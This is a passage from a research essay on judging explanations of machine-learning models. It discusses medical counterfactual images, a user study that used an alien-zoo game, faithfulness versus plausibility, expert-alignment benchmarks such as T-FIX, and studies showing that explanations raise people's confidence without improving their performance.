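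An ophthalmologist could easily imagine the missing images, which are plausible in the domain but rare in the data. Their absence can mislead someone who reads the counterfactuals as a description of the classifier. If no counterfactual contains a laser scar, the classifier may not respond to scars, the diffusion model may be unable to draw them, or the settings may have favoured small changes. The same uncertainty applies to the lung tiles in Žigutytė and colleagues' study that still had squamous features after the prediction changed to adenocarcinoma. They suggest that the classifier may weight other features more heavily, but the generator may also have failed to remove the squamous ones.

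A generator can also make the opposite error and add something that the classifier ignores, just as the earlier face generator might change hair and eyes together. Medical knowledge makes this error harder to notice. If a classifier uses only microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), the generator may also add exudates, the yellowish deposits that often accompany them. An ophthalmologist will recognize both as signs of retinopathy and have no reason to suspect that the classifier ignores the exudates.

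Diffusion models do seem to contribute changes of their own. In Ilanchezian and colleagues' experiments, the diffusion model removed lesions even with only the ordinary classifier's weak guidance. Garcia and colleagues' method erases lesions without using a classifier, so its mammograms can't by themselves show what any classifier uses. The team made the images as extra training data and decided against comparing predictions before and after the change because they thought it would reveal little about what a classifier had learned.

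The OCT scans with the wrong thickness show how realism can conflict with faithfulness to the classifier. Most of the diseased scans in that dataset were advanced cases, and Ilanchezian and colleagues suspect that the classifier learned to rely on texture and ignore thickness. If they are right, a "healthy" scan with normal texture but the wrong thickness accurately reflects what the classifier learned. A better generator that also corrected the thickness would make the scan more convincing to the ophthalmologists, but it would remove the clue that the classifier doesn't use thickness.

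One way to avoid the generator's additions is to make counterfactuals without a generator. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calculates the change from the classifier alone, but leaves the question of whether clinicians find the images useful to future work. A less drastic option is to keep the generator, undo one part of a counterfactual at a time, and query the classifier again. If removing the exudates leaves the prediction unchanged, the generator probably added them without affecting the classifier's decision.

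### True explanations that make no medical sense

The pink tint has no established role in diagnosing melanoma, so a dermatologist who judged the counterfactual by whether it made medical sense would reject it, even though the colour experiment confirmed that the classifiers respond to the tint. DeGrave (2024) describes similar cases in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*. One skin-cancer system responded to the purple ink that surgeons use to mark skin. Systems for detecting a collapsed lung on X-rays relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after finding the collapse.

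A counterfactual that removes the drain, leaves the lung collapsed and changes the prediction to "healthy" would correctly explain a classifier that relies on the drain, even though removing a drain doesn't cure a collapsed lung. The image is also plausible, since every patient with a collapsed lung looks like this before treatment. A generator whose training images of collapsed lungs mostly show drains may change the two together, and the result would look like sensible reasoning about lungs. In this case, a synthetic image that follows medical knowledge instead of the usual pattern in the data would better reveal the classifier's mistake.

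But limiting the changes to features that ought to matter would hide the mistake. Some routine preparation can have the same effect. One of Žigutytė and colleagues' datasets contained images with colours that had already been standardised, which makes it harder to discover any reliance on stain. They left the colours of the other slides unchanged to study that influence. Screening can also hide mistakes. DeGrave and colleagues discarded images with visible artefacts, which is reasonable if the GAN caused them, but a study that also discarded medically odd changes would have missed the pink tint.

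Dermatologists can recognise a suspicious change without knowing its cause. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, darker-looking skin around the lesion was consistently associated with malignant predictions in ordinary photographs. The GANs may have reproduced poor lighting, different camera settings or darker skin, and dermatologists can't tell which from the images. A classifier that reacts to any of these could be unfair to patients with dark skin, because cameras often reproduce their skin tones less accurately. Finding the cause would require photographs that vary lighting and skin tone separately.

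The audit also gives a reason not to choose a classifier by how well it agrees with doctors. Of the five classifiers, Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but others were better at identifying melanoma. A pink tint could also change the predictions of some of the classifiers, including Scanoma.

None of these studies asked clinicians to use the counterfactuals to predict a classifier's output on a new image. Žigutytė and colleagues propose comparing counterfactuals with heatmaps, which highlight the regions that influenced a prediction, to find out whether counterfactuals make expert review more efficient.

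## Experiments on what human judgement of explanations measures

A pathologist who approves of a counterfactual tile confirms that the change makes medical sense, but not that the classifier relies on it. Approval also may not show that an explanation is useful, because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them. Computed realism may not show usefulness either, because people don't necessarily learn from a case that lies close to the training data.

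### Learning from counterfactuals in an alien zoo

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, built a game to find out which counterfactuals help people learn. The player starts with a zoo of ten aliens and, in each of 12 rounds, feeds them up to six leaves from each of five plants. The number of aliens rises or falls depending on how good the diet is. After every second round, the player sees their last two diets, each with a counterfactual diet that would have worked better.

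The hidden rule is that more of plant 2 makes the pack grow faster, but only if the diet also has one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. The other two plants make no difference. A decision tree learned this rule from data and determined how the aliens responded.

For a diet *x*, one group of players saw the closest counterfactual, which is the diet *x′* that minimises

$$\ell\bigl(h(x'),\,y'\bigr)+C\,\theta(x',x)$$

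Here *h* is the decision tree and *y′* is the better result. The first term penalises a diet that misses that result, θ penalises changes to the player's diet, and *C* sets the balance between them. The other group saw counterfactuals that minimise the same quantity but must also belong to a set of plausible diets. Kuhl and colleagues restricted this set to diets that occurred in the training data, whereas some methods define it as the regions where data are dense.

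They made the training data sparse so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. They took 10,922 records from a full dataset that had 100 copies of each of 32,768 diets. If they drew these records at random, about 72% of the diets never appeared in the training data, although all of them were possible in the alien world. The restriction therefore excluded many possible cases, like the earlier example of the fast boat that slows down.

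Kuhl and colleagues expected the diets from the training data to help players more. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 74 after removing those who had rushed or answered carelessly. In the last round, the 40 players who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs than the 34 who saw diets from the training data, by about 1.1 standard deviations. The paper also reports a significant difference in round 11 (p = 0.012), but apparently without correcting for tests on all 12 rounds. With that correction, the p-value would be about 0.14. Each round also multiplies the pack by a factor between 0 and 2, so a few good choices can produce a large gap by the end.

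Despite this difference, the two groups found the counterfactuals almost equally helpful, with average ratings of 3.70 and 3.64. The more successful group also showed no better understanding of the rule. When Kuhl and colleagues asked which plants mattered, its members got 2.9 of the five right on average, against 3.2 in the other group and 2.5 expected from guessing. The difference between the groups was not significant. The closest counterfactuals seem to have helped players feed the aliens better, but there is no evidence from the study that they helped players understand the model better.

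Small changes might help by making it easier to see which change mattered. Suppose a player feeds the aliens three leaves of plant 2 and nothing else. One leaf of plant 4 is enough to make plant 2 count, and the closest counterfactual can add only that leaf. If the resulting diet is missing from the training data, the other group may see a diet that also changes plants 1 and 3, which hides the change that mattered. Kuhl and colleagues add that people may find a counterfactual more plausible when it differs less from what happened, so the closest diets may have felt more plausible than those the study classed as plausible.

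The result may not carry over to experts. Nobody knows what aliens eat, so no diet could seem odd to a player, whereas a fisheries officer would immediately notice an impossible boat and might stop trusting the explanation. The game contained no impossible diets, so it can't show how much harm impossible cases do. The result is better evidence against restricting counterfactuals to the training data, because the restriction excluded useful cases but no impossible ones.

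### People's own counterfactuals for misread images

Almost everyone is an expert reader of handwritten digits. Delaney and colleagues used digits and quick sketches to study what people change when they explain a classifier's mistake. In two studies, participants made their own counterfactuals for misclassified images, and the researchers compared these with the output of four algorithms for the same mistakes.

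The simplest algorithm, Min-Edit, searches for the smallest change in pixels that changes the classifier's prediction to the target class. The other three are also designed to keep the image realistic. CEM-PN and VLK use a neural network trained to compress and rebuild images. They favour images that the network rebuilds accurately, since this suggests that the images resemble the training data. VLK also moves the image closer to typical examples of the target class. Revise searches only among images that a generative model can produce.

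People made meaningful changes that were larger than minimal edits and brought the image closer to a prototype, or typical member, of the correct class. For example, if a classifier reads a 9 with a gap in its loop as a 4, a minimal edit might adjust a few scattered grey pixels, whereas a person would probably close the loop.

This affects how the usual measures rank the two kinds of counterfactual. Proximity measures add up the pixel changes, so they score the larger human edits as worse than minimal ones. Prototypicality measures compare the edited image with typical members of the target class, and on these people did better than the algorithms. A researcher could therefore make machine-made counterfactuals look as plausible as human ones, or less plausible, by choosing the measure.

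Two differences between the studies may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the alien zoo, where people learned more from small changes. One is that a player can easily see one extra leaf, while a few altered pixels may be invisible. The other is that Delaney and colleagues' participants made counterfactuals and did not have to learn from them. People might still learn more about a classifier from edits they would never make themselves.

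A person who closes the loop of the 9 is showing what a 9 should look like. They have no special access to the classifier, which may have misclassified the digit because of the stroke's thickness. Human-made counterfactuals are therefore a good standard for judging whether an explanation looks natural to people, but they are a poor way to check whether it matches what the classifier does.

### Agreement with people as a test of faithfulness

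In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should not use human judgement to test faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Reference answers written by people have the same weakness. An explanation of a wrong prediction should be as faithful as an explanation of a right one, but people tend to mark what the model should have used. The argument applies to the human rationales that Mihaila and colleagues used to score LIME-LLM.

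*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) presents a thought experiment in which an explanation stays the same but the system it describes is replaced. Readers will find the explanation exactly as convincing as before, although it may no longer be true. With the earlier boat models, credits of (1, 0) describe *f* correctly and *g* incorrectly. A fisheries officer who sees only the credits cannot notice that *g* has replaced *f*.

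An explanation that improves users' decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights revealed nothing about how the model processed the text.

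People can still take part in a test of faithfulness if the right answer is determined by the model's output rather than their opinion. In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The researcher then compares the prediction with the actual output.

Domain-plausible cases suit a version of this test in which the participant predicts the output for a new case. Suppose the officer sees the credits for a steady fast boat, which scores 1, and has to predict the score of a fast boat that slows down. If the officer assumes that a slow minimum speed reverses the sign of the credit for minimum speed, the interventional values of (4, −3) give 7 for *g* and those of (1, 0) give 1 for *f*, which are both correct. The conditional values of (½, ½) give 0, which is wrong for both models. An officer might guess the answer from knowledge of boats,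 so the test needs a comparison group without explanations and some cases where the model behaves unlike an expert.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every simplified explanation will fail somewhere. They suggest grading it separately for different models and tasks, or for different regions of the input space. For an expert, a sensible region would be every case that could occur. An explanation could then count as faithful enough for a fisheries officer even if it failed on boats that cannot exist.

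*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives a similar warning about agreement, and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of the field, found this warning in several other papers. In medicine, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) recommends testing plausibility and fidelity separately, then testing whether the explanation helps with the clinical task.

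### Why experts' agreement might still matter

The main argument for plausibility as a criterion is that an explanation has to make sense to its users. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a prerequisite for understanding an explanation, and understanding as a prerequisite for using it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), another review, includes plausibility among its criteria because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. Even *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, which separates plausibility from faithfulness, notes that people won't use an explanation they dislike, however much it would help them.

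But experts can understand reasoning that they reject. The dermatologists in DeGrave and colleagues' audit noticed and described the pink tint, although they would not use it themselves. To do this, they only needed images they could interpret. This supports requiring that the cases in an explanation be possible, but not that the model's reasons be medically correct.

*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) gives a better argument for plausibility. Doctors can use it to check the model's decisions, because if the explanation looks wrong, the decision may be wrong too. This check depends on explanations being faithful, which the paper also requires.

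Suppose a model is right for 80 of 100 patients. Faithful explanations look sensible for 72 of those 80 and for only 4 of the 20 it gets wrong. A doctor can then be about 95% confident in a decision with a sensible explanation (72 of 76), but only 33% confident in one with a strange explanation (8 of 24). If someone changes the explanations so that all 100 look sensible, the doctor can be only 80% confident in each decision, so the explanations would be less useful even though they would get higher ratings. I think this is the best reason not to choose an explanation method by how often experts agree with it.

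### Scoring explanations against experts' criteria

A study that aims to measure expert alignment itself should at least make its method explicit. The COVID-19 and vessel study described some rules as meaningful but gave no rating protocol. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) provides a protocol that anyone can rerun. The benchmark scores the written explanations that language models give for their own answers, and it needs neither a model's training data nor synthetic neighbours.

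The benchmark has seven tasks, two in cosmology, two in psychology and three in medicine, with 100 examples each. For each task, a language model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria that experts use. Domain experts then removed wrong criteria, added missing ones and revised the list until they agreed on it. Ten experts took part across the three fields. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that age over 65 raises the risk of rapid progression and death.

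A second language model, GPT-5-mini, scores each explanation as follows:

1. Split the explanation into claims that each state one fact.
2. Remove claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction. About 77% of claims survive this step.
3. Group the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to. One claim can belong to several groups.
4. Give each group 1 if it fully matches the criterion, 0.5 if it partly matches and 0 if it doesn't.
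5. Give each claim the highest score of any group it belongs to, and give removed or unrelated claims 0.
6. Average the scores of all the claims.

In symbols, if *G*ₖ is the group of claims for criterion *k* and *s* is its score, an explanation with claims *c*₁ to *c*ₙ gets

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{k:\,c_i\in G_k}s(G_k)$$

Suppose an explanation makes five claims. Two belong to fully matching groups, one belongs to a partly matching group, one relates to no criterion, and the filter removes the last. The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.5.

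Averaging favours explanations that leave things out. An explanation that mentions only the patient's age can score 1, while one that covers four criteria perfectly and adds an irrelevant remark scores 0.8. The thresholds can also be too rigid. In an example from the paper, a claim that a patient is at risk at 72 fully matches the age criterion, but the same claim about a patient of 64 may match only partly, even though few doctors would see much difference between 64 and 66.

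Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models in January 2026. The table shows the scores of three models when the prompt asked only for an answer and an explanation.

| Task | GPT-5.2-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the universe from maps of matter | 0.901 | 0.774 | 0.836 |
| Type of supernova or similar object | 0.845 | 0.781 | 0.668 |
| Politeness of a conversation | 0.882 | 0.827 | 0.891 |
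| Emotion in an online comment | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.900 |
| Safe areas to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.538 | 0.753 | 0.685 |
| Risk of cardiac arrest | 0.539 | 0.675 | 0.337 |
| Risk of sepsis | 0.425 | 0.376 | 0.562 |

More elaborate prompts, such as asking a model to question its own reasoning, generally didn't raise scores. Scores were mostly lower in medicine than in the other fields. This may partly reflect the scoring, because Havaldar and colleagues had to revise the scoring prompts further before the medical experts largely agreed with the labels. The main numerical check covered 35 examples, annotated by doctoral students in machine learning whom the experts had trained. Each expert reviewed only 10 to 20 claims for their own task.

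The correlation between expert alignment and accuracy was mostly weak or statistically insignificant. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that successful language models don't appear to rely on expert reasoning. The scores can't establish this, because a written explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. A model could use the patient's age without mentioning it, or mention it only because medical textbooks do.

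Researchers could adapt the method to rules from LORE or weights from LIME. Fisheries experts would list the signs of trawling, and the score would be the share of a rule's conditions that match the list. This would have made the vessel comparison much easier to check. But it would still penalise a faithful explanation of a model with strange reasoning, such as the earlier newsgroup classifier.

### Language models as judges of faithfulness

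Other researchers have asked language models to judge faithfulness directly. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and DiCE, from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity and faithfulness. GPT-5.4 did this in the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. For faithfulness, they prompted it to rate how closely the explanation reflected the real reasoning of the model being explained.

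Explanations scored 4.25 for faithfulness on average on synthetic datasets and 3.84 on real ones. This is weak evidence in favour of synthetic data, because the comparison doesn't test synthetic neighbours or rules from any domain. The synthetic datasets came from standard functions that generate abstract patterns, such as two interlocking half-moons, and the researchers both trained and explained the models on these patterns. The gap is also only about a third of a standard deviation, and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call the differences between the two kinds of dataset modest.

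The gap may exist because the real datasets concern tumours, phone customers and house prices. A language model has information about these subjects that it can use to judge an explanation odd, but it has no such basis for judging explanations of abstract features. If so, the latter score higher because the model has no grounds to doubt them. The mix of explanation methods might also differ slightly between the two groups, which would matter because the method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings.

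A larger problem with that 87% is that the prompt named the explanation method, and the language model couldn't query the model being explained. It may have rated SHAP highly because its training data often describes SHAP as faithful. The ratings barely correlated with the results of a removal test (−0.13). They correlated strongly with measures of stability, at up to 0.75, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect a general difference between SHAP and LIME.

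They also compared the language model's ratings with those of 48 people recruited online. Across 32 combinations of explanation and quality, the correlation was 0.69. Some of this agreement probably comes from differences between the qualities, since most people would rate a short list of features as more clear than revealing. Each quality had only four explanations to compare, far too few to show whether the ratings agree on that quality. Even perfect agreement on faithfulness would be weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, because neither the participants nor the language model had access to the reasoning of the model being explained.

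### Confidence, preference and performance

Researchers can more easily test whether an explanation helps people, because they can compare people's work with and without it. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) reports such a test with analysts who reviewed cases and could escalate them. The analysts felt more confident and better informed with the explanations, but they escalated cases at the same rate as before and their performance didn't improve.

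*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) tested how different styles of AI advice affected people judging whether claims were true. Participants' confidence rose with every style, including those that didn't improve accuracy. The style participants liked best didn't reliably improve accuracy, and the style that improved it most was only moderately popular.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found a similar pattern in explanations written by language models, though they tested the explanations on language models rather than people. A model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the Shapley values for each prediction into prose, using an approach that had earned high quality ratings in earlier work. The same two language models then did five tasks with and without the prose.

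In one task, the readers estimated the size of the prediction's error. Some saw the right explanation, and others saw one written for a different week.

| Explanation shown | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The right one | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| One for a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The right explanation raised readers' confidence by a small but statistically significant amount. The irrelevant one raised it nearly as much, but the increase fell just short of significance. Neither improved accuracy significantly. In another task, which resembled forward simulation, readers predicted whether the output would rise, fall or stay about the same after a change to the three most influential features. They were right 53.3% of the time without the prose and 57.9% with it, but this difference was not significant either. The experiments were too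 small to rule out a modest benefit.

The last task is the most relevant to domain plausibility. Lukassen and colleagues altered the records so that recent electricity use looked too low for winter or too high for summer, and asked the readers whether each prediction was reliable. Without the prose, the readers flagged 30% of the altered cases and 5% of the normal ones as unreliable. With it, they flagged 15% and 1.7%, so the prose seems to have made them more trusting in general. The prose described the Shapley values for the altered inputs accurately, but its fluency made the inputs themselves seem less strange. If people respond in the same way, an expert who receives only a written summary of synthetic neighbours may be less likely to notice that some of them are impossible.

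Ratings sometimes do predict how useful an explanation is. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), participants rated explanations meant to help someone find their way with incomplete information. The explanations they rated as more helpful also led participants in other tests to take shorter paths. People know from experience what makes directions useful, and they can picture someone following them. They have much less experience of what makes a description of a neural network useful, so their ratings of such descriptions deserve less trust.

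Practising specialists may need explanations most in the cases where they are least able to judge them. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a system that writes reports on why industrial tests failed. Experienced practitioners said they needed little help with familiar failures but that the reports could be more valuable for complex or unfamiliar ones. They also found that a plausible but wrong conclusion could misdirect an investigation.

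The same practitioners valued the log entries quoted in the reports, even when they rejected the proposed cause. An explanation of a prediction could similarly show an expert the synthetic cases and the model's answers to them, along with any summary. The expert could then reject an impossible case or a bad summary without losing the rest of the evidence. To find out whether this helps, researchers would have to measure performance as well as opinion. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations for medical imaging, proposes that clinicians both rate the explanations and carry out the clinical task with and without them.
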